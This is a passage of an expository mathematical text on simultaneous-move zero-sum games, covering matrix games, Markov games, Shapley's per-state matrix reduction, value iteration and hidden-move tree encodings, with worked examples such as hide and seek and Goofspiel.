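# Simultaneous Moves, Turn-Based Models and the Reduction of Markov Games to Matrix Games

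## Matrix games, game trees and Markov games

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties do. In chess and many other games, the players take turns. In others they choose simultaneously, as when two bidders hand in sealed offers or two children play rock, paper, scissors. A simultaneous-move game can run for many rounds, with both players seeing the result of each joint choice before making the next. *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games* (Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) gives auctions, autonomous driving and many video and board games as examples. The three standard ways to represent such a game are a matrix, a tree, and a set of states with rules for moving between them. The theory is simplest for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

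### One simultaneous choice

In matching pennies, each player lays down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's coin. The column player pays the row player 1 if the coins match, and the row player pays the column player 1 if they differ. The table lists the row player's payoffs.

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **tails** | −1 | 1 |

If the row player always plays heads, a column player who notices can play tails and win 1 every round. Always playing tails is just as exploitable. If the row player instead tosses a fair coin, they win 1 half the time and lose 1 half the time, for an average of 0, whether the column player chooses heads or tails. Knowing the row player's method then no longer helps the column player. Any uneven mix can be exploited. For example, a row player who chooses heads 60% of the time loses 0.2 a round on average to an opponent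 who always plays tails.

Matching pennies is a matrix game, which is a two-player zero-sum game played once. One player picks row i, the other picks column j, and the column player pays the row player the entry aᵢⱼ. A player who must commit to a single action can be sure only of the worst payoff that action allows. The row player can therefore guarantee the largest of the row minima, and the column player can limit the loss to the smallest of the column maxima. In matching pennies these values are −1 and 1, a gap of 2.

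Randomising closes the gap. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y, the expected payment is xᵀAy, the sum of xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ over all rows and columns. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite matrix game has a number V with

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = V = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

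This is the minimax theorem, and V is the value of the game, the expected payoff that the row player can guarantee and that the column player can keep the row player from exceeding. The row player could therefore announce the probabilities in advance without losing anything, as long as the outcome of the random draw stays secret.

Karlin and Peres (2015) prove the theorem geometrically in *Game Theory, Alive*. The left side can never exceed the right, so suppose it were strictly smaller, and let λ be a number between the two. If λ is subtracted from every entry, no mix of columns in the new game holds every row to 0 or less. Each mix of columns gives a list of payoffs, one per row. These lists, together with all lists that are at least as large in every row, form a closed convex set that does not contain the origin, so a flat surface separates the set from the origin. The direction perpendicular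 to that surface has no negative coordinates. Rescaled to sum to 1, it is a mixed strategy that earns the row player more than 0 against everything. In the original game that strategy earns more than λ, which contradicts the choice of λ.

The proof shows that good mixed strategies exist, and linear programming finds them. Against a fixed x, a mix of columns yields an average of what the single columns yield, so the row player need only check the single columns. For a game with m rows the program is:

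- maximise v
- subject to x₁a₁ⱼ + x₂a₂ⱼ + … + xₘaₘⱼ ≥ v for every column j
- with x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The largest feasible v is the value. For matching pennies, the constraints are x₁ − x₂ ≥ v and x₂ − x₁ ≥ v. Adding them gives v ≤ 0, and x₁ = x₂ = ½ achieves v = 0. Rhoads and Bartholdi (2012), in *Computer Solution to the Game of Pure Strategy*, write out the program for a game with rows (1, −2, 3), (−4, 5, −6) and (7, −8, 9). Mixing the rows with probabilities (¼, ½, ¼) earns 0 against each column, and mixing the columns with the same probabilities holds each row to 0, so the value is 0.

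Games with two rows and two columns need no program. Let the top row be a, b and the bottom row c, d. First look for a saddle point, an entry that is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. If there is one, it is the value, and neither player has to randomise. If there is none, the row player picks the probability p of the top row that makes both columns equally good: pa + (1 − p)c = pb + (1 − p)d. Solving gives p = (d − c)/(a + d − b − c), and the value is

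V = (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c).

Karlin and Peres work through the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 4), where the formula gives 12/6 = 2 and p = ½. The check for a saddle point matters because the formula can give the wrong value when there is one. Their matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0) has a saddle point worth 2 in the top left corner, but the formula would return 1.5.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a matrix game, a pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each strategy guarantees its player the value of the game. Unlike in general games, a player can therefore choose an equilibrium strategy without guessing which equilibrium the opponent will play.

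### The same choice as a tree

An extensive-form game represents the order of moves, which a matrix cannot. It is a tree in which one player, or chance, moves at each node, each branch is an action, and each leaf gives the payoffs. Drawing matching pennies as a tree requires one player to move first, and here the row player does.

```
                    row player
                   /          \
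               heads          tails
                 /              \
        column player - - - column player
           /     \             /     \
       heads    tails      heads    tails
         1       −1         −1        1
```

Without the dashed line, the column player would see the first coin, answer heads with tails and tails with heads, and win 1 every time. Backward induction solves a finite game from its last decisions to its first. Here it replaces each of the column player's nodes with the row player's payoff after the best reply, −1, and then lets the row player choose between −1 and −1. This gives the tree the value −1, although the value of matching pennies is 0.

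The dashed line fixes the mismatch by joining the column player's two nodes into one information set, a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. The column player must therefore behave the same way at both nodes, which again leaves only heads, tails or one mix of them, and the value is 0 again. Bošanský and colleagues describe the same device for rock, paper, scissors, in which one player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down before the other responds. The tree with the dashed line is the hidden-move encoding of the game, which keeps its value and optimal strategies, and the tree without the line is the serialised game.

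A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single node, so players know all earlier moves when they choose their own. The serialised game has this property, but the hidden-move encoding does not. In zero-sum games with perfect information there is always a deterministic optimal strategy, whereas imperfect information often forces players to randomise, as Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*.

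The serialised game and the hidden-move encoding also have different subgames. A subgame is a part of a game that starts from a commonly known position and can be played as its own game. In the serialised game, each of the column player's nodes starts a subgame. In the hidden-move encoding, neither node does, because separating it from the rest of the tree would split an information set. The only subgame is therefore the whole tree, and simple backward induction, which solves one node at a time, cannot be applied.

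A Nash equilibrium can rely on a threat that a player would do better not to carry out. *Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer, 2022) illustrates this by modelling the Cuban missile crisis as a small game tree that is not zero-sum. The United States either does nothing, for payoffs of 0 to itself and 2 to the Soviet Union, or responds. After a response, the Soviet Union chooses between nuclear war, at −1000 for both, and compromise, at 2 for the United States and 1 for the Soviet Union. Doing nothing, paired with a Soviet plan to go to war, is a Nash equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its plan alone. But if the United States did respond, the Soviet Union would do better to compromise. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

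A player can randomise in a game tree in two ways. One is to choose a complete plan at random before play begins, where each plan fixes an action at every information set. With d information sets and k actions at each, there are kᵈ such plans. The other is to use a behavioural strategy, which randomises separately at each information set and needs only one distribution over k actions per set. Behavioural strategies can produce the same distributions over outcomes as random plans, as long as the player has perfect recall, meaning that the player never forgets what he or she once knew or did.

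### Play that moves from state to state

Trees have a drawback of their own. Two different histories may lead to the same situation, and a tree draws that situation twice. If play can go on forever, so does the tree. A Markov game, or stochastic game, describes situations instead of histories. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, defines one by the following parts:

- a finite set S of states, with a probability distribution for the starting state
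- a finite set Aᵢ of actions for each player i, where one action from each player makes up a joint action a
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the players choose a in state s
- rewards rᵢ(s, a), one for each player
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

In each round, the players see the state, choose their actions simultaneously and receive their rewards. The game then moves to a randomly drawn next state. Player i tries to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) over rounds t = 0, 1, 2, …, so a reward counts γ times as much as the same reward one round earlier. γ can also represent the probability that play continues after each round. A game with a fixed number of rounds does not need discounting because its sum is finite.

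A Markov game with one state and one round is a matrix game, and one with a single player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting under uncertainty. Turn-based games are also a special case. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* describes them as the subclass of "concurrent" games in which each state belongs to one player and only that player chooses an action there.

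A strategy in a Markov game may use the whole history of play. Some strategies use only the current state and the round number, and stationary strategies use only the current state. When the number of rounds is fixed, the round number usually matters because good play depends on how many rounds are left. In discounted two-player zero-sum games without a last round, stationary strategies suffice for optimal play. Lloyd Shapley proved this in 1953 in the paper that introduced the model.

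The players of a Markov game know everything that has happened. All they lack is the choice the opponent is making right now. Bošanský and colleagues call games of this class stacked matrix games, and an exercise in Karlin and Peres shows why the name fits. An inspector may visit a factory once in n days, and each day the worker cheats or stays honest. Catching the worker pays the inspector 1. Missing a day of cheating costs 1, and so does an inspection that finds nothing while days remain. If the inspector waits and the worker is honest, the two play the same game again with one day fewer. The last day on its own has value 0. The first day of a two-day game is then this matrix:

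| | cheat | honest |
|---|---|---|
| **inspect** | 1 | −1 |
| **wait** | −1 | the one-day game, worth 0 |

One entry in the matrix is itself a game. Replacing that entry with the game's value and applying the 2×2 formula gives −⅓. Putting −⅓ in the same position gives the matrix for the three-day game, which has a value of −½.

The terminology for this class can mislead because sources describe the same games differently. Some game theorists speak of games with perfect information and simultaneous moves, because every player knows the entire past. *Representations of Games*, a section of an AI textbook, counts simultaneous action as a case of imperfect information, because a player who does not know the other's current choice does not know which node of the tree the game has reached. Like games of imperfect information, these games can require players to randomise, as matching pennies shows.

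### Goofspiel

Many experiments on simultaneous moves use a card game called Goofspiel, or the Game of Pure Strategy. Ross (1970) gives the rules in *Goofspiel*. One player holds the 13 hearts and the other the 13 diamonds, while the 13 spades lie shuffled and face down between them. Each round, the players turn up a spade, then each chooses a card from their hand and both reveal their choices simultaneously. Whoever shows the higher card wins the value of the spade from the other, with the ace worth 1 and the king 13. If they tie, nobody wins anything. The players then discard all three cards, and the game ends after 13 rounds. Some versions split the value of a tied spade between the players, which makes no difference when only the gap between their scores counts.

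When Goofspiel is modelled as a Markov game, the state consists of the two hands, the spades still face down and the spade on show. The action is the card a player bids, the reward is plus or minus the value of the spade, and the only chance event is the turn of the next spade. A fixed plan fails badly because an opponent who knows it can answer the king with the ace and every other card with the card one higher, losing only one of the 13 rounds. Good play is also hard to guess. Rhoads and Bartholdi solved the full game by computer and found that when the first spade is the ace, the optimal strategy bids a 4 nearly half the time and never bids the ace.

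A small version of the game, with four cards per suit, shows how the descriptions differ in size. Ross calculated that each player has more than 8.4 billion complete plans, so a single matrix for the whole game would need that many rows and columns. A tree has to list every way to play the game out, and the formula of Rhoads and Bartholdi gives (4!)³ = 13,824 of them. Solving the game state by state takes 4 four-by-four matrices, 192 three-by-three and 432 two-by-two, plus some trivial last rounds.

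Besides size, the choice of representation affects which methods can solve a game. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, a software library of games and learning algorithms, point out that one can turn any simultaneous-move game into a tree with hidden moves. One reason they give for still representing such games separately is that methods working state by state can sometimes solve them, though not imperfect-information games in general. Plain backward induction solves the serialised game, but in matching pennies this gave the wrong value.

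## Keeping moves simultaneous: Shapley's reduction to one matrix game per state

Backward induction gave matching pennies the wrong value because the tree split one joint choice into two. Keeping the choice joint avoids this error. The solver builds a matrix wherever the players choose and includes the value of later play in its entries, as with the one-day game in the inspector example. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, extended this idea to games that have no last day to start from. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call his model the first general dynamic model of a game.

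In *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, Becker and Sunberg (2025) argue for simultaneous moves, citing cases such as pursuit, where neither side can wait to see which way the other turns. A turn-based version of the game is too optimistic for the second mover, who sees the first move before choosing. Hiding the first move removes this error, but Becker and Sunberg object that general methods for hidden information cannot exploit the fact that a Markov game is "a sequence of NFGs" (normal-form games, which are matrix games in the two-player zero-sum case). The strength of this objection depends on how the matrices in the sequence are related.

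### A game that stops by chance

Shapley's original model differs from the discounted Markov game in that play can stop and payments are added without discounting. In state s, the players choose actions a and b, and the column player pays the row player r(s, a, b). Play then moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, b) or stops. Shapley requires a positive probability of stopping after every pair of actions in every state.

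Although play can last any number of rounds, the expected total is finite. Let q be the smallest stopping probability anywhere in the game and M the largest payment in either direction. As Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, sets out, play survives each round with probability at most 1 − q, so the expected total is at most

M + (1 − q)M + (1 − q)²M + … = M/q.

A discounted Markov game is a special case. If play stops with probability 1 − γ after every round, whatever the players do, it reaches round t with probability γᵗ. Each payment in round t is therefore weighted by γᵗ in the expected total, as it is under discounting.

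The conversion also works in the other direction. *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) treats a game with varying stopping probabilities as one whose discount factor depends on the state and the actions. A single discount factor is enough if the game gets one extra state, where all payoffs are zero and which play never leaves. This conversion sets γ = 1 − q, where q is the smallest stopping probability, divides every transition probability by γ, and sends the remaining probability to the extra state. For example, if the smallest stopping probability is 0.2, then γ = 0.8. A pair of actions that stops play with probability 0.6 continues with probability 0.4 in the original game. In the discounted version, it continues with probability 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and otherwise goes to the extra state.

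The two models therefore cover the same games. Raghavan notes in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that later researchers adopted the discounted version, which the rest of this section also uses.

### The matrix at a state

Suppose the players have a list v with one number for each state, where v(s) is what the rest of the game is worth to the row player from state s. The choice in state s is then a matrix game. The entry in row a and column b is

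r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The first term is the payment now. The second is the average worth of the next state, discounted by one round. Both depend on what the two players choose. Call this matrix Aₛ(v).

The list v may only be a guess. In that case the value of Aₛ(v) is a new guess at the worth of state s. The Shapley operator T makes this update in every state at once:

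(Tv)(s) = the value of Aₛ(v).

Shapley proved that exactly one list v\* satisfies Tv\* = v\*, and that it contains the value of the game from each starting state. He also proved that each player has an optimal stationary strategy, which is to use an optimal mixed strategy of the matrix Aₛ(v\*) whenever play is in state s.

A game of hide and seek illustrates the theorem. A hider and a searcher each pick left or right. If the searcher finds the hider, play ends, and the hider pays the searcher 1 if found on the left or 2 if found on the right. If the searcher misses, nobody pays and they play again, with discount factor γ = ½. Only one state involves a choice, so v is a single number, and a miss is worth v/2 to the searcher.

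| | hide left | hide right |
|---|---|---|
| **search left** | 1 | v/2 |
| **search right** | v/2 | 2 |

The searcher collects at most one payment, of at most 2, so v/2 is at most 1. If v/2 is below 1, the matrix has no saddle point and the 2×2 formula gives its value as (2 − v²/4)/(3 − v). Setting this equal to v leads to the equation v² − 4v + 8/3 = 0. The smaller root is

v = 2 − √(4/3) ≈ 0.845.

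The larger root, about 3.15, is not a second solution, because with v that large the matrix would have a saddle point and the formula would not apply.

The searcher looks left with probability (2 − v/2)/(3 − v) = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732. The matrix is symmetric, so the hider also chooses left with this probability. The searcher mostly looks on the left, where the payoff is smaller, because both hiding places must be equally good for the hider, who loses more when found on the right. If a miss is worth w to the searcher, finding the hider is worth 1 − w more than a miss on the left and 2 − w more on the right. The two hiding places are therefore equally good when the odds of searching left are (2 − w) to (1 − w). If a miss were worth nothing, these odds would be 2 to 1. Here w is about 0.42, which raises them to about 2.73 to 1.

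### Games with a last round

Farina gives a procedure for games with a fixed number of rounds, backward induction with joint moves, which doesn't require finding a list that T leaves unchanged. After the last round every state is worth 0, so the last round's matrices contain only the rewards. Solving them gives the worth of each state with one round to go. Those numbers go into the matrices for the round before, and so on back to the start. The value of a game with n rounds is therefore the result of applying T n times to a list of zeros.

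*Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2015) proves this in a few lines. The row player uses an optimal mixed strategy of the first matrix in the first round, then plays optimally in the shorter game that starts from the state reached. This guarantees the row player the value of the first matrix, and the column player can hold the row player to that value in the same way.

In the hidden-move encoding of matching pennies, backward induction fails because no subgame begins at the second player's move. With joint moves, each induction step covers a whole round and starts where both players know the state, so it never splits an information set.

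In the hide-and-seek game, the same steps give the following results for the searcher.

| Rounds left | Value | Probability of searching left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.728 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.731 |
| no last round | 0.845 | 0.732 |

The best mix changes with the number of rounds left, but the change soon becomes tiny as that number grows, because distant rounds count for little.

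The work grows with the number of states and rounds, not the number of histories, which is why four-card Goofspiel needed so few matrices.

### Why the fixed point is the value

The induction cannot start without a last round. Shapley's theorem replaces that starting point with a fixed point, a list that T leaves unchanged. The proof takes four steps.

**The value of a matrix changes by no more than the largest change in its entries.** Suppose two matrices of the same size have corresponding entries that differ by at most d, and the first has value V. A mixed strategy that guarantees the row player V in the first matrix guarantees at least V − d in the second, because no entry is lower by more than d. The second matrix's value is therefore at least V − d. Swapping the two matrices shows that it is also at most V + d.

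**T brings any two guesses closer together.** Suppose the lists v and w differ by at most D in every state. The matrices Aₛ(v) and Aₛ(w) contain the same rewards and differ only in the future term, which is γ times the average of v or w over next states. These averages differ by at most D, so the matrix entries differ by at most γD. By the first step, so do the values of the two matrix games. This makes T a γ-contraction.

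**T has exactly one fixed point.** When T is applied repeatedly to any starting guess, each change is at most γ times the size of the one before. The changes therefore have a finite sum, and the guesses converge to a limit v\*, which T maps to itself. If there were a second fixed point at a distance D from v\*, T would leave both points unchanged while bringing them within γD of each other, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is less than 1, D must be 0.

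**Playing the matrices guarantees the fixed point.** Let the row player use an optimal mixed strategy of Aₛ(v\*) whenever play is in state s. Whatever has happened so far, the column player's next choice is a column or a mix of columns, and the row player's strategy earns at least v\*(s) against all of them. If sₜ is the state and rₜ the payment in round t, then after every possible history

the expected value of rₜ + γv\*(sₜ₊₁) is at least v\*(sₜ).

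Multiply this inequality by γᵗ and add up the first n rounds. The v\* terms of neighbouring rounds cancel, except at the two ends:

expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv\*(sₙ)) ≥ v\*(s₀).

As n grows, the last term on the left goes to zero, so the row player's expected discounted total is at least v\*(s₀). By the same argument, the column player can keep the row player from getting more, so v\*(s₀) is the value of the game.

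The fourth step does not limit the column player's memory. A column player who records every past move and adapts to it gains nothing over one who looks only at the current state. The row player can even announce the mixed strategy for every state in advance, as in a single matrix game.

Kalogiannis uses a slightly different version of the last step, in which the game ends after t rounds and the column player then pays the row player v\* of the state they have reached. In this modified game, the same strategies guarantee v\* exactly. The real game has no such final payment and continues after round t. These differences matter only if play survives t rounds, which has a probability of at most (1 − q)ᵗ, so their effect vanishes as t grows.

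The proof needs little more than a value for each matrix and a factor below 1. Takahashi (1962), in *Stochastic Games with Infinitely Many Strategies*, extended the proof to infinite sets of actions under technical conditions on the payoffs and transition probabilities. He also allowed strategies that change from round to round, treating the same state in different rounds as different states, and found that the value stayed the same.

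### How the matrices depend on each other

In one sense, a Markov game is a sequence of matrix games. Once the players know v\*, they can treat each round as a separate matrix game and ignore the past, since the entries already include the value of future play. But they can't write these matrices down from the rewards alone, because the entries for one state depend on the values of other states, and often on the state's own value too. Changing a reward in one state can therefore change the best mix in another. The order in which play visits the matrices depends on the players' choices and on chance.

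Solving the reward matrices separately therefore gives wrong answers. In the hide-and-seek game, the rewards alone form a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). Its value is ⅔, and its optimal strategy picks left with probability ⅔. If the searcher uses this strategy every round, a hider who always hides on the left cuts the searcher's expected total to 0.8, although the optimal mix for the whole game guarantees 0.845. The same mistake hurts the hider more, because a searcher who always looks right then earns an expected total of 1.

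The gap can be much larger. In an example from Renault, the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right. If they choose top and left, the payoff is 0 and they choose again. Top and right, or bottom and left, fix the payoff at 1 for that round and all later ones. Bottom and right fix it at 0. The reward matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so on its own it has value ½, and the optimal strategy for each player is an even mix.

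Scaling the payoffs so that a payment of 1 in every round is worth 1 in total makes values comparable across discount factors. With this scaling, the game's value and the row player's optimal probability of choosing top are both 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which is about 0.91 for γ = 0.99. A row player who mixes evenly gets only ½ against an opponent who always plays right. The reward matrix omits the other chance that the row player gets after top and left, which is worth almost as much as winning when γ is close to 1.

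The reward matrices do give optimal strategies in two cases. One is when the players' choices have no effect on the next state. The future then adds the same amount to every entry of a matrix, which shifts its value but not its optimal strategies. The simplest example is playing the same matrix game repeatedly. The other case follows from a result of Takahashi's. If every reward matrix has value 0, the whole game has value 0, whatever the transition probabilities are. The fixed point v\* is then all zeros, so the matrices contain only the rewards.

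### Value iteration

The third step of the proof is also an algorithm, called value iteration. It starts with any list v₀ and applies T repeatedly, solving one matrix game per state in each iteration. Starting from 0 in the hide-and-seek game, it gives 0.667, 0.810, 0.838 and 0.844, the values of the games with one to four rounds.

After n iterations, the largest error in any state is at most γⁿ times the largest error of the starting guess. Reducing this bound tenfold takes 4 iterations if γ = 0.5, 230 if γ = 0.99 and about 2,300 if γ = 0.999. The actual error can fall faster. In the hide-and-seek game, the bound halves with each iteration, but the error shrinks to about a fifth. This is because the future counts only after a miss, and near the solution the searcher misses only about 39% of the time.

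A drawback of this bound is that it depends on the error of the starting guess, which is unknown. Vrieze gives limits that use only numbers the algorithm has already computed. Let m be the smallest change in any state during the last iteration and m′ the largest, counting a fall as a negative change. Then the true value of every state s satisfies

vₙ(s) + mγ/(1 − γ) ≤ v\*(s) ≤ vₙ(s) + m′γ/(1 − γ).

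In the fourth iteration of the hide-and-seek game, the estimate rises by 0.0057. The estimate for the state where play has ended stays at 0, so m = 0 and m′ = 0.0057. Since γ/(1 − γ) = 1 here, the value lies between 0.8439 and 0.8496.

A strategy computed from estimated values can lose much more than the error in those values. Sorin proves in *Discounted Stochastic Games* that a stationary strategy that falls short by at most ε in each state's matrix Aₛ(v\*) can lose up to ε/(1 − γ) over the whole game, because the shortfall can recur every round. If the value estimates are off by at most δ, the matrix entries are off by at most γδ. A strategy that is optimal for the estimated matrix then falls short by at most 2γδ in the true one, because the estimated matrix's value may be γδ too low and the strategy may earn γδ less than that value in the true matrix. The total loss is therefore at most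 2γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and errors of 0.01 in the values, this worst-case bound is 1.98, so a solver has to compute the values much more precisely than the strategies need to be.

Solving every matrix exactly is also feasible only when there are few enough states to list. For larger games, programs learn the values or estimate them from samples.

### Hoffman and Karp's alternative

Value iteration finds an optimal strategy for every matrix along the way but carries only the values forward. Hoffman and Karp (1966), in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, proposed a method that also uses the strategies. They designed it for games that never end, and Vrieze describes how it works with discounting:

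1. Build the matrices from the current list of values.
2. Find an optimal mixed strategy for the column player in each matrix.
3. Hold this strategy fixed in every state and compute the most that the row player can earn against it over the whole game.
4. Use the results as the new list of values, and repeat.

The third step is easier than solving a game. When one player's stationary strategy is fixed, the other faces a Markov decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the fixed player's choices. Vrieze proves that solving this process gives a best reply, even among strategies that use the whole history. The other player therefore has a best reply that uses a single fixed action in each state. Solving the process is also a simple way to find the exploitability of any stationary strategy.

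In the hide-and-seek game, the first iteration starts from the reward matrix, so the hider chooses left with probability ⅔. The searcher's best reply is to look right every time, which earns 1. In the second iteration, v = 1, so a miss is worth ½ and the hider's probability of choosing left rises to ¾. The searcher's best reply is now to look left every time, which earns 0.857.

Another method, by Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak (1969), fixes both players' strategies in each iteration and computes the resulting payoffs. This table compares the three methods on the hide-and-seek game, whose value is 0.8453 to four decimal places.

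| Iteration | Value iteration | Hoffman–Karp | Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6667 | 1.0000 | 0.8571 |
| 2 | 0.8095 | 0.8571 | 0.8453 |
| 3 | 0.8383 | 0.8462 | 0.8453 |
| 4 | 0.8439 | 0.8454 | 0.8453 |

Value iteration approaches the answer from below here because its starting value, 0, is too low. Hoffman and Karp's method approaches it from above. Each of its estimates is the most that a searcher can earn against one particular strategy of the hider, so it is never less than the value of the game and is also a limit on the hider's losses with that strategy. However, the method requires solving a decision process in every iteration. Vrieze describes a family of methods by Van der Wal that lie between these two. They improve the row player's reply a chosen number of times instead of computing the best one. One improvement per iteration gives value iteration, and infinitely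 many give Hoffman and Karp's method.

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method is so fast in this example because it amounts to Newton's method for the equation Tv = v, as long as the value of each matrix varies smoothly with v. However, it does not always converge. A 1973 paper claimed that it does, but Vrieze reports that the proof was wrong and that Van der Wal found a counterexample. Raghavan gives a sufficient condition for convergence, which limits how much the players' actions can change the transition probabilities. The hide-and-seek game violates this condition, but the method still converges on it.

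Raghavan also summarises an experiment from Michèle Breton's doctoral thesis, on random games with 15 states and 15 actions in each. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method was the fastest whenever it converged. Of the other two methods, which are sure to converge, value iteration was better at finding nearly optimal strategies, and Hoffman and Karp's method was better at approximating the values.

### Irrational values and running time

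All these methods approximate the solution, and for games with joint moves this is often unavoidable. A matrix game with rational entries has a rational value, which linear programming can find exactly. In the hide-and-seek game, the rewards, probabilities and discount factor are all rational, but the value is 2 − √(4/3), which is irrational and so can't be computed from them by a finite number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Raghavan gives another example with value (−4 + 2√13)/3, and Vrieze gives one with value √5.

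The linear program for a single matrix shows where the difficulty comes from. In that program, the row player's probabilities are unknown and the payoffs are known. In a Markov game, the payoffs contain unknown values as well, so the constraints multiply probabilities by values and are no longer linear. These products disappear if only the column player's choice affects the next state. For each column b in each state s, the constraint then becomes

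Σ xₛ(a) r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) v(s′) ≥ v(s),

where xₛ(a) is the probability that the row player chooses a in state s. The first sum runs over the row player's actions and the second over the next states. Every term is linear, so a single linear program that maximises the sum of all the v(s) solves the whole game exactly. Parthasarathy and Raghavan published this method in 1981.

According to Raghavan, games with perfect information, where at most one player has more than one action to choose from in each state, also have rational solutions if their data are rational. This guarantee does not generally hold when players move simultaneously.

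Value iteration can still approximate irrational values to any desired accuracy, and it is efficient if γ stays well below 1. But a discount factor such as 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes only about 50 binary digits to write down, while the error bound requires roughly 2⁵⁰ iterations. The running time can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the game's description.

Researchers have made rapid progress on this case. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) used the monotonicity of T (raising a guess never lowers the result) to reduce approximating Shapley's values to a standard problem about fixed points of monotone functions. In *Monotone Contractions* (2024), Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues combined monotonicity with the contraction property. For a game with n states and an allowed error of ε, their method's running time grows roughly as log(1/ε) to the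 power n/3. *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (2026) reduced the exponent to the order of √n log n.

In October 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* gave the first quasipolynomial algorithm. Its running time grows slightly faster than any polynomial in the input size but much more slowly than an exponential. A polynomial-time algorithm for the same fixed-point problem would also solve Condon's simple stochastic games in polynomial time, a long-standing open problem. Players in those games take turns and see every move, so simultaneous moves are not the only obstacle to a fast solution.

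## Encoding simultaneous choices as hidden moves in a tree

Shapley's method builds a matrix wherever two players choose simultaneously. Many solvers instead work on extensive-form games, where only one player moves at each node. The hidden-move encoding fits simultaneous choices into this format by having one player move first and hiding that move from the other. For finite games, this changes neither the value nor the equilibria, and it lets any solver that accepts such trees handle simultaneous-move games. But the tree can be far larger than the set of states.

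### The construction

Matching pennies needed a single dashed line. A Markov game with a fixed number of rounds needs the same device in every round:

1. The first player chooses an action, writes it on a piece of paper and lays the paper face down.
2. The second player chooses an action. The tree has a separate node for each thing the first player may have written, and one information set joins these nodes.
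3. Both players see the two actions, and chance draws the next state.
4. The next round starts in the same way. Every possible history so far gets its own copy of it.

Each leaf gives the total reward along the path that leads to it, with later rewards discounted if the game has a discount factor.

Lanctot and colleagues use rock, paper, scissors as their example. As a matrix game, it has these payoffs for the row player:

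| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the tree, the first player has one node with three branches. The second player has three nodes with three branches each, which makes nine leaves, one for each entry in the matrix. Each player has one information set and therefore three plans, which are the rows and columns of the matrix. If the first player plans paper and the second plans rock, play ends at a leaf worth 1, which is also the entry in the paper row and rock column.

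The two descriptions also agree for mixed strategies. If the players use probabilities x and y, play reaches the leaf for row i and column j with probability xᵢyⱼ, so the expected payoff is xᵀAy in both. The value is 0, and the optimal strategy is to choose each action with probability 1/3. If the second player could see the first player's choice, each of the three nodes would be a separate information set, and the second player would have 3³ = 27 plans. One of these plans always wins by playing paper against rock, scissors against paper and rock against scissors.

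The encoding puts the choices in an order that the real game lacks, but they still count as simultaneous in game theory because neither player learns the other's choice before deciding. The information set represents this lack of communication. *Games in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2020) gives the example of one player on Earth and another on Mars, so far apart that light takes minutes to travel between them. If each decides before news of the other's decision could arrive, neither can react to the other. Special relativity does not even give such a pair of decisions a fixed order, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first.

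### Kuhn's theorem

The idea that hidden moves and simultaneous choices are interchangeable dates from the start of game theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described a game as a series of moves and what each mover knows. They then reduced it to a matrix by letting each player choose a complete plan before play begins, without seeing the other's plan. Harold Kuhn's *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953) gave the tree with information sets its modern form. His trees are more general than von Neumann's model, which requires all histories in one information set to have the same length.

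Kuhn also proved that players with perfect recall lose nothing by using behavioural strategies, which makes large trees manageable. For every way of choosing a complete plan at random, there is a behavioural strategy that reaches each node with the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

At each information set, the equivalent behavioural strategy assigns an action the probability that a plan drawn from the mixed strategy chooses it, given that the plan's own moves allow play to get there. For example, suppose the hide-and-seek game from the previous section lasts two rounds, and the searcher tosses a coin to choose between the plans "left, then left again after a miss" and "right, then right again after a miss". Under the equivalent behavioural strategy, the searcher looks left with probability ½ in the first round and, after a miss, repeats the first choice with certainty.

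This requires memory, because a searcher who forgot the first choice would have one information set in the second round instead of two, and would have to use the same mix after either choice. The searcher could not then reproduce the coin toss between the two plans, since starting on each side half the time would sometimes lead to switching sides. In the encoding of a Markov game, both players see all past actions at the end of each round, so they have perfect recall as long as their information sets record what they have seen.

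### When two trees describe the same game

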